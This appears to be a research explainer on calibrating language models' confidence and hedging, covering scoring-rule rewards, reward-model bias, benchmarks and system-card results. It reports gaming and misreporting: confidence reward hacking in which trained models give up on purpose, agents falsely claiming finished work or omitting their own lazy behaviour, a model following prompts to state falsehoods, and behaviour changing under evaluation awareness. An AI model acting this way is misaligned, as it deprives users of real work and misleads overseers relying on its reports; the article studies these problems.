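| Stated confidence | Distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

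A proper scoring rule also discourages blanket hedging. The model that is right on 99% of famous capitals and 41% of obscure ones has an average Brier loss of 0.21 if it gives 70% confidence every time. The loss falls to about 0.13 if it gives 99% for the famous capitals and 41% for the obscure ones.

The rule can score words as well as numbers if the developer assigns a confidence level to each phrase. Suppose a plain answer counts as 98% and "I think" counts as 70%. The model minimizes its loss by using whichever is closer to its real confidence, so it should hedge below the midpoint, 84%, and answer plainly above it.

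### Wrong answers on purpose

A reward that scores only the model's stated confidence has a loophole. The model can answer "Paris" with 0% confidence when asked for the capital of Mauritania. That response is perfectly calibrated and loses nothing, whereas an honest "Nouakchott, 70%" loses 0.21 on average under the Brier score.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by giving the model one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier loss. If the model reports its confidence p honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². Answering Nouakchott earns 0.49 on average, and answering Paris earns 0. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer it thinks likeliest and stating its real confidence in it.

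The balance between the two parts matters because a model can always earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The table shows the average reward for an honest answer when the developer subtracts the Brier loss once, the Brier loss twice, or the logarithmic loss. Wherever the figure is negative, the model earns more by giving the deliberately wrong answer.

| Chance of being right | One Brier loss | Two Brier losses | Logarithmic loss |
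|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues didn't find clear evidence that models exploit this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did, and named it "confidence reward hacking". They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions from supplied passages, after removing two of the passages at random. Its accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

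| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus one Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus two Brier losses | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model had learned to give answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That isn't dishonest, and a developer who wanted a model to abstain below 50% might choose two Brier losses on purpose. But on one set of maths problems, both faulty rewards led the model to stop trying on problems that were worth attempting. Its accuracy fell to almost zero, even on the easier problems, which the same model solved 53% of the time when it was rewarded only for right answers.

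### A mixture of bets

Tan and colleagues also explain which rewards are safe. They start from a quiz devised by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 75% sure breaks even by answering, and it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

If the model states its confidence before t is chosen, the developer can draw t at random and enter the model's answer in the quiz whenever the stated confidence is above t. A model that overstates its confidence enters quizzes that it loses on average, and one that understates its confidence misses quizzes that it would have won. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that encourages both honesty and effort is equivalent to a mixture of these quizzes, apart from constants and a possible bonus for being right. The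 reward that Damani and colleagues use is the mixture in which t has density 2(1 − t), so low thresholds come up more often than high ones.

This lets a developer account for stakes without making the model misreport its confidence. For medical questions, the developer could draw high thresholds more often. The model would still do best by reporting its true confidence, but confusing 98% with 99.9% would carry a larger penalty.

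A reward can also favour caution. Tan and colleagues tested a range of safe rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and the trained models generally erred in the direction their reward favoured. But the most cautious reward, which draws all thresholds equally often, cut accuracy on the easier maths problems from 53% to 33%, a drop the theory doesn't predict.

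### Results with checkable answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence. They trained it on 20,000 questions with some of the relevant passages removed and, separately, on 15,000 maths problems. The table compares their reward with a reward for right answers alone. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence.

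| Test | Accuracy, right answers only | Accuracy, with Brier loss | Calibration error, right answers only | Calibration error, with Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing passages | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| Same model, six unfamiliar tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Same model, five unfamiliar tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

Accuracy fell slightly overall but rose on one group of unfamiliar tests. Answers got longer, from 92 tokens to 249 on the passage questions, mostly because of the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the model used only 113 tokens and its calibration error was 9 points. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on right answers reduced calibration error only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

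An error of 21 to 25 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score but avoided its loophole in another way. Their model, Llama 3 8B, first answered a trivia question. The researchers then held that answer fixed, asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and applied the reward only to that rating, so the model couldn't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. They also capped the loss to keep it finite.

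Calibration error fell from 35 points to 2, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. The improvement only partly carried over to other kinds of questions. On medical exam questions, the error fell from 45 points to 11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, the error stayed at about 29 points, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

A probe trained on the same model's internal state did almost as well on the trivia questions, with an error of 2 points and an AUROC of 0.82. This suggests that the untrained model's internal state already contained much of the information about its errors, but its answers didn't include it.

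These experiments used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and trained them to state numbers. A chatbot that says "I think" would also need to convert those numbers into words.

### Correcting the reward model's taste for confidence

Most conversations have no answer key, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, worked with the reward model instead. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and made two versions of each answer, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The reward models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair.

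One of their two corrections gives the reward model extra training. It learns to score the better answer higher when the stated confidence is high, and the worse answer higher when the stated confidence is low. In symbols, it minimises

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a reward gap into a probability.

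The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The program removes the stated confidence s from the answer, gets a score r for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent scores, m. The adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

If an answer scores 3 when the average is 1, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 4.6, and stating 30% confidence lowers it to 2.2. If an answer scores below average, stating high confidence lowers its reward.

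Neither correction is a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model that expects a score even slightly above average does best by claiming 100% confidence. The answer a rater prefers also isn't always more accurate. If both answers in a pair name Nouakchott and the rater preferred the livelier one, the extra training teaches the reward model that the duller one deserves low confidence.

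The results reflect this. These figures are for Llama 3 8B answering without written reasoning:

| Training | Common sense: calibration error | Common sense: AUROC | Science: calibration error | Science: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 17 | 0.58 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Retrained reward model | 12 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted scores | 5 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.59 |

Calibration error fell, but on these tests the models got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They may just have become less confident about everything. On school maths without written reasoning, they were right about 11% of the time and still overstated their chances of being right by 80 points or more. Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied both corrections to their trivia questions and found errors of 33 and 36 points, about the same as for the untrained model.

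Leng and colleagues offer evidence about helpfulness in ordinary conversation, which the other training studies lack. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the model trained with ordinary RLHF scored 8.00, the one trained with the retrained reward model scored 8.05, and the one trained with adjusted scores scored 7.87. On a harder set of technical requests, they scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. So a model can be trained on raters' preferences and still state lower confidence with little loss of helpfulness, at least when only a quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask for a confidence.

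### Training the words themselves

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge in words, without using raters or correct answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works like this:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other samples that don't contradict it.
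3. Convert that share into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for more than 90%.
4. Have another model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Train the original model to imitate the rewritten answers.

If the model answers Nouakchott in seven samples out of ten and Nouadhibou in the other three, the training data contains both answers in roughly those proportions, each with a suitable hedge. The model should therefore learn how to word each answer without changing how often it gives it.

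Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half, on a single processor. The researchers scored how closely the model's wording matched its agreement with itself, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when simply asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. It did about as well on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by about half a point to 3.6 points, depending on the test and how the hedge was added.

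Asking a model to express uncertainty is easier than training it to, but less effective. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that such instructions raised the same score by up to 0.2, and that the best wording varied from model to model.

The trained model's answers can be strange to read, though. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to be the director. On the main test, it labeled 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". The low confidence was justified, because the questions were obscure and the model got fewer than a quarter of them right. But "I don't know" would be clearer than a name with a statement that it is almost certainly wrong, so the method needs a threshold below which the model abstains. The method also can't flag errors that the model repeats in every sample.

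Yeh and colleagues adjust the hedging after the model has answered, without retraining it. Their program estimates how confident the answer sounds and corrects that estimate using answers already marked right or wrong. It then looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The correction, called Platt scaling, shifts and stretches the estimate's log-odds. For example, if the shift were −1 with no stretch, an answer that sounds 90% sure should sound about 77% sure, so the language model might add "probably".

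This cut calibration error by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question, and it works on a model whose internals the developer can't access. But Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as its scaling factor is positive. If the original wording didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the corrected figures won't either.

### Hedging as a way to avoid errors

When a reward counts false statements, a model can lower the count by committing itself to less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this in a model that writes long descriptions of images. A judge model compares each description with a reference, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. A description that says an awning is "possibly red, or orange" is hard to mark wrong, so the researchers multiply the reward by

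exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

where n is the number of vague phrases, such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B", f is a free allowance that depends on length, and c sets the severity. With an allowance of two phrases and c at 0.1 (both invented), a description with seven such phrases would keep about 61% of its reward.

This formula counts hedges whether or not they are justified. That is tolerable for descriptions of a clear photograph, because the photograph usually shows what is true. But the formula would recreate the problem with raters if it were applied to questions about obscure capitals, because the model would lose reward for every honest doubt it expressed beyond its allowance. The judge's instructions contain a better rule, which treats a hedge as an error only when the image supports a definite statement.

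Models can also avoid errors by leaving things out. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, false claims fell quickly, but the descriptions became much shorter and omitted more of what mattered. Counting errors claim by claim made this trade-off adjustable but did not remove it. Descriptions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts when all errors were penalized equally, and 1.32 and 0.92 when serious errors were penalized more heavily.

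### Fixing one bias and feeding another

A correction aimed at something else can remove hedges by accident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted points for length. At the heaviest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, they found these changes:

| Measure | No length penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
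| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

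Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and a rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, for which the heaviest penalty deducts 0.72 points. With the researchers' β of 0.02, the formula for RLHF's ideal endpoint would multiply the phrase's odds by exp(−36), which is effectively zero, if nothing else in the reward favoured it. Their training run stopped far short of that endpoint, but any developer that shortens answers because users complain about padding risks losing hedges too, even short ones like "I think", because they are the easiest part of a sentence to cut.

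Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. Even if the model's confidence had stayed at 80%, it would have become more overconfident, because it was getting more answers wrong.

A developer that removes a reward model's dislike of hedges, as *One Bias After Another* does, may end up with a trained model that is longer-winded or more flattering instead. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because training produces new answers that aren't in the collection. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model, or to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, stated confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They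 also recommend repeating this with at least two different starting models.

### Answers that nobody can mark

A scoring rule can only be applied if we know whether the answer was right. This is easy to check for a question about a capital city, but not for career advice or a reading of a poem. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a judge model or a reward model could grade such answers. But a proper scoring rule would then train the model to report how likely the judge is to approve its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

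Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also 70% of wrong ones, about the share that evaluators accepted in one comparison by Wen and colleagues. If a model is 50% likely to be right, the judge will accept its answer 85% of the time, so the model maximizes its reward by stating 85% confidence. That figure rises as the model gets better at persuading the judge. A calibration reward based on fallible judges could therefore train overconfidence while appearing to prevent it.

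Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is attractive here because it measures agreement between samples, which doesn't require judging whether they are true. But agreement is a poor measure of doubt when answers can differ without contradicting each other, as two pieces of career advice can.

Sometimes the material a model has doesn't contain the answer to a question. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should then say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or offer a guess with a confidence near zero. It may be best for the reader if the model does both in words, saying what information is missing and offering a guess that it labels as a guess.

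### Long answers

If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. A model trained to give one confidence for the whole answer would correctly output 35%, and a reader would distrust ten fairly reliable claims without knowing which ones to check.

The obvious remedy is to score each claim separately. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence to every sentence and scores each confidence with a logarithmic rule. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence for each answer to questions with several answers. Its calibration error fell from 53 points to 8, but its AUROC reached only 0.69, compared with 0.86 for questions with one answer.

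Scoring each claim separately gives the model a new way to cheat. Suppose the developer averages the Brier loss over an answer. A model that is 70% sure that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania has an expected loss of 0.21. If it adds nine sentences that are 99% certain, such as "Mauritania is in Africa", the average falls to about 0.03. The model could also lower its loss by leaving out the doubtful claim. So the developer also has to check whether the answer covers what the user needed, which again requires a judgement of quality that no scoring rule provides.

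### When the preference reward pulls the other way

A chatbot's developer can't train on calibration alone, because raters' preferences also teach tone, relevance and much else. If those preferences still favour confident wording, the model settles on a compromise. Suppose the developer gives the Brier loss a weight of w, and the preference reward rises by s points as stated confidence goes from 0 to 100%. The model then maximises

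s × c − w(c − p)²

and the best stated confidence is c = p + s / (2w). With s at 1 and w at 5, the model overstates its confidence by 10 points. It says 80% when it is 70% sure, and 100% whenever it is at least 90% sure. Its answers stay in the right order below that ceiling, so a reader could learn to discount them. With w at 1, the exaggeration is 50 points, and every answer that is at least 50% likely to be right gets a stated confidence of 100%.

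The conflict can be much worse when the model chooses between two wordings. If a plain answer counts as 98% confidence and "I think" as 70%, a model that is 70% sure reduces its Brier loss by only 0.078 when it hedges. Raters in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined penalised hedges by the equivalent of about 0.18 points, so the calibration reward would need a weight of more than 2.3 to outweigh the penalty. The OpenAssistant reward model penalised hedges by 5.89 points, which would require a weight of about 75. The reward for right answers would have to increase along with that weight, or the model would start giving up on purpose, and the combined reward could outweigh much of what the raters had taught it about everything else.

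Reducing the reward model's penalty for hedges first makes more sense, because a modest calibration reward is then enough. A developer could also train the wording last, as Eikema and colleagues did with models that had already had instruction training. But companies update their chatbots often, and a later round of preference training with the same raters would remove the hedges again unless the developer kept the calibration reward.

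## Checking whether a model hedges honestly

A developer that often updates its chatbot needs to notice when an update has removed honest hedges. Most of the tests developers use to compare models can't show this because they check only whether an answer is right, and they also reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which draws on research by Adam Kalai and colleagues, explains how tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores higher whenever p is above zero. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess September 10 and have a 1-in-365 chance of a point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses like this will outscore an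 equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance.

Hedging usually doesn't change the score. "I think it's Nouakchott" earns the same point as "It's Nouakchott". So these tests discourage abstaining, raters discourage hedging, and training under both pressures gives a model little incentive to express doubt.

OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
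|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, got more than half of its attempted answers wrong, so under that rule either model would have scored higher by never answering.

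Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" would get 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) made the same criticism of eight of the ten.

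### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is a quiz, which Tan and colleagues later built on, whose instructions would state a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. When t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or +0.6.

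| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 50% (lose 1) | Target 75% (lose 3) | Target 90% (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Exams for people have used penalties like this for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state its confidence target. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the target is 50% and abstain if the target is 75%. If the test doesn't state the target, the model has to guess how cautious the tester wants it to be.

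Announcing the target also lets a tester check for overconfidence without asking the model for a percentage. Suppose a model gets the same 1,000 questions twice, and answers 600 at a target of 75% but 400 at 90%. The 200 answers it withheld the second time should have been right between 75% and 90% of the time. If they were right 50% of the time, the model was overconfident. If the model answers the same 600 questions at both targets, it is probably ignoring the instruction.

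The proposal has two weaknesses as a test of hedging. It scores answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know", so "I think it's Nouakchott" gets the same score as "It's Nouakchott". Kalai and colleagues concede that these categories are incomplete, since a model can signal doubt in other ways, such as hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. A model could also learn to follow a stated 75% confidence target in a test but keep answering without hedging in conversation, where users don't state a target.

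High targets also need very clean answer keys. If one answer in ten is wrong in the key, a model that answers every question correctly will still lose points on a tenth of them, and at a target of 90% it will average zero. The right target also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies from user to user. Kalai and colleagues accept that a tester's choice of target may be arbitrary, but argue that it's still fair if the model is given the target in advance.

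OpenAI argues that one more test of honesty has little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing, so it wants the main scoreboards to change.

### Benchmarks that count wrong answers

Benchmark scoring has changed in part. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for abstaining. This scoring is the same as a confidence target of 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

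By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had made *AA-Omniscience* one of ten tests in its main ranking of models, according to the benchmark's results page. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also covers it. A revised legal benchmark that the company runs goes further in one respect, because it gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, such as an invented precedent, even if the document meets every criterion. The announced target was the more original part of the proposal, but the penalty for errors has spread more visibly.

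Scores have risen quickly. In the launch paper by Jackson and colleagues, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In November 2026, on a version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

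A model can raise its net score by knowing more or by guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's early lead to guessing less, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. By the following summer, Anthropic's strength had shifted to accuracy. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on net score and on accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucinations.

The hallucination rate here means the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partly. Combining the published figures gives an approximate breakdown for two of the current leaders:

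| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 knows more, but when it doesn't know, it usually answers anyway. Which model is better depends on the penalty. If wrong answers cost nothing, Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points. If they cost 3 points each and neither model changed its answers, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. (Told of that penalty, Fable 5.1 might abstain more, which is the reason for announcing it.)

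The hallucination rate is a poor measure by itself, because a model can lower it by refusing to answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, and its name suggests it has only about a billion parameters. OpenAI points out that ignorance can make honesty easier, since a model with no knowledge of Māori can say "I don't know", while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Since it wasn't among the top three on net score, it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

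None of these figures measures whether the wrong answers were hedged. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it on this benchmark, and the score is the same whether or not it adds "I think".

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives results for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. The model answered from memory, without web search, and its net score was 0.57 (57 on the usual scale). This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

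A net score of 57 means that the model was right on between 57% and about 79% of questions and wrong on at most about 22%. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, but its net score barely changed, so its right and wrong answers must have risen by about the same amount. About five of every ten extra answers were therefore right, and the benchmark gives those ten answers about the same score as ten abstentions. A user would probably want them only if they came with a hedge, and a test that sorts answers into right, wrong and abstained can't show whether they did.

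Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 in the same month. Using public questions probably doesn't explain the gap, because the average difference between public and private scores was only 0.2 points across 86 models on the revised version. Part of the gap may arise because Fable's safeguards route some questions to other Claude models, and the two testers may also have used different settings. Scores are safest to compare within one tester's list.

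Anthropic also reports results from a test called MASK. According to Scale AI, MASK first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure, so the test measures honesty separately from accuracy. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to follow system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) that asked it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it described the claims as false but "low-harm".

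This matters for honesty, but it's a different fault from overconfidence. A model that is 70% sure the capital is Nouakchott and says flatly that it is has overstated its belief without contradicting it. Excessive hedging also gets limited attention. In about 4,100 automated investigations of each model, Anthropic scored "overly hedged answers", but as part of a measure of evasiveness on sensitive social and political topics.

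In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" when expert teams used it to plan biological research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. A quiz would miss this kind of miscalibration because no answer key lists how novel an idea is. Experts had to judge that by reading the work.

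### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

OpenAI has a test that covers hedging directly, as one part of a much broader check. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well the company's models follow the Model Spec, which ranks a confident wrong answer below a hedged one. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 focus areas, each based on an important clause in the Spec. It works like this:

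1. A researcher, helped by a model, writes a short conversation that tests one clause, and a note on what would count as following it.
2. The model under test replies.
3. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median counts.
4. A score of 6 or 7 is a pass, and anything lower is a fail.

GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5.3 Instant 84%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI trained to add fewer caveats, scored two percentage points higher than GPT-5 Instant, but that difference is only about 12 prompts and could easily be chance.

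This kind of test can catch a model that never hedges when the Spec clearly calls for it, or that hedges a fact everyone knows. Outsiders can also read the prompts and dispute them. But 596 prompts spread over 225 areas is fewer than three each on average. If a clause on uncertainty has three prompts, a model can get only four possible scores on it, which is too few to support any conclusion about calibration. Guo and Wolfe call the picture "low-resolution" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often users ask such things.

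The pass mark also hides differences in severity. OpenAI considers adding a needless "If I remember correctly" to a right answer a minor fault and confidently making something up a serious one. If the grader gives the first a 5 and the second a 1, both fail.

A bigger limitation is that the grader is given only the reply. If the reply is "I think it's Nouakchott", the grader can check whether the hedge looks appropriate but not whether it is honest, because the reply doesn't show whether the model gave Nouakchott in 70 attempts out of 100 or in all of them.

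Using a model as the grader adds some risk of bias, given how some AI judges treat hedged answers. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by writing sample replies, having people label whether each followed the Spec, and checking that the grader agreed. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also scored highest, so it may have favoured its own answers. Anthropic tested its own models for this kind of favouritism by telling them that a flawed transcript came either from Claude or from another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the transcript came from Claude, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. If GPT-5 Thinking is similar, favouritism wouldn't explain much of its lead.

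### Agents' reports on their own work

The Model Spec Evals don't yet cover agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent usually ends with a report, and the user may read nothing else. If the agent reports "I fixed the bug but couldn't run the tests" rather than the plain assertion "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass", the caveat acts as a hedge because it helps the user judge how much to rely on the fix.

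These reports are in one way easier to check than answers about capitals. An agent leaves a log of the commands it ran and the errors it met, so a grader can compare the report with the log. If the agent never ran the tests, its claim that "all the tests pass" was unjustified even if they would have passed. The grader can establish this from the log without measuring the model's internal confidence.

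Models have improved a great deal on this measure. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's later audit, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models.

But the card with the 4.6% figure also describes problems in real use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's account of 886 sessions inside Anthropic, where Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The two findings can both be true, because an agent that reports a guess about the cause of a fault as established may still describe all its actions correctly, and a test for false accounts of its work could miss the problem.

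Omissions are even harder to catch, because every sentence in the report can be true. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scored omissions separately, including failures to disclose the model's own bad or lazy behaviour. The model did about as well on these measures as other recent models, even though it had improved on false claims of completion.

Suppose a user asks an agent to total the sales in twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports "Total sales: $1.1 million." Like a model that answers "It's Nouakchott" when it is 70% sure, the agent has failed to mention its uncertainty, but here the missing file gave it a visible reason for doubt. A tester can measure this by removing a file on purpose and counting how many reports mention that it is missing.

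The tester should also leave all the files in place in half of the runs. An agent that ends every report with "some data may be missing, so please verify" would always pass the first test, but its warning would be worthless because it would appear whether or not any files were missing.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from simulations of mundane tasks. The objection is fair if the concern is how a model would behave with a great deal of power, but it is weaker here because most of the harm from overconfident reports happens in mundane tasks.

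### When the model knows it is a test

A model might hedge more carefully when it suspects that someone is grading it. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during audits and found that awareness of being tested appeared to shape something the model did in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Transformer reports a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. The outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

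A bare list of trivia questions is easy to recognise as a test. A developer could instead take questions from real conversations, with users' permission, and wait until the answers can be checked. Questions about next month's election results or football scores would work well, although they test forecasts rather than memory. If the model hedges 30% of its wrong answers in a formal test and 10% in ordinary use, the 10% figure is the one that matters to users.

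### A practical test set

A developer could check most of this with about 2,000 factual questions, ranging from capitals everyone knows to facts the model will mostly get wrong. The prompts shouldn't mention confidence. A grader should remove the hedges before marking each answer against the key, so it can't mistake "I think" for an error.

The first thing to measure is how often answers with each kind of wording are right. A few broad groups are enough, since Liu and Cohan found little difference between models' individual hedging phrases. The developer should also ask a separate group of people how likely they think an answer with each wording is to be right. Invented results might look like this:

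| Wording | Answers | Right | Share right | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,500 | 1,350 | 90% | 95% |
| Hedged | 400 | 240 | 60% | 65% |
| "I don't know" | 100 | – | – | – |

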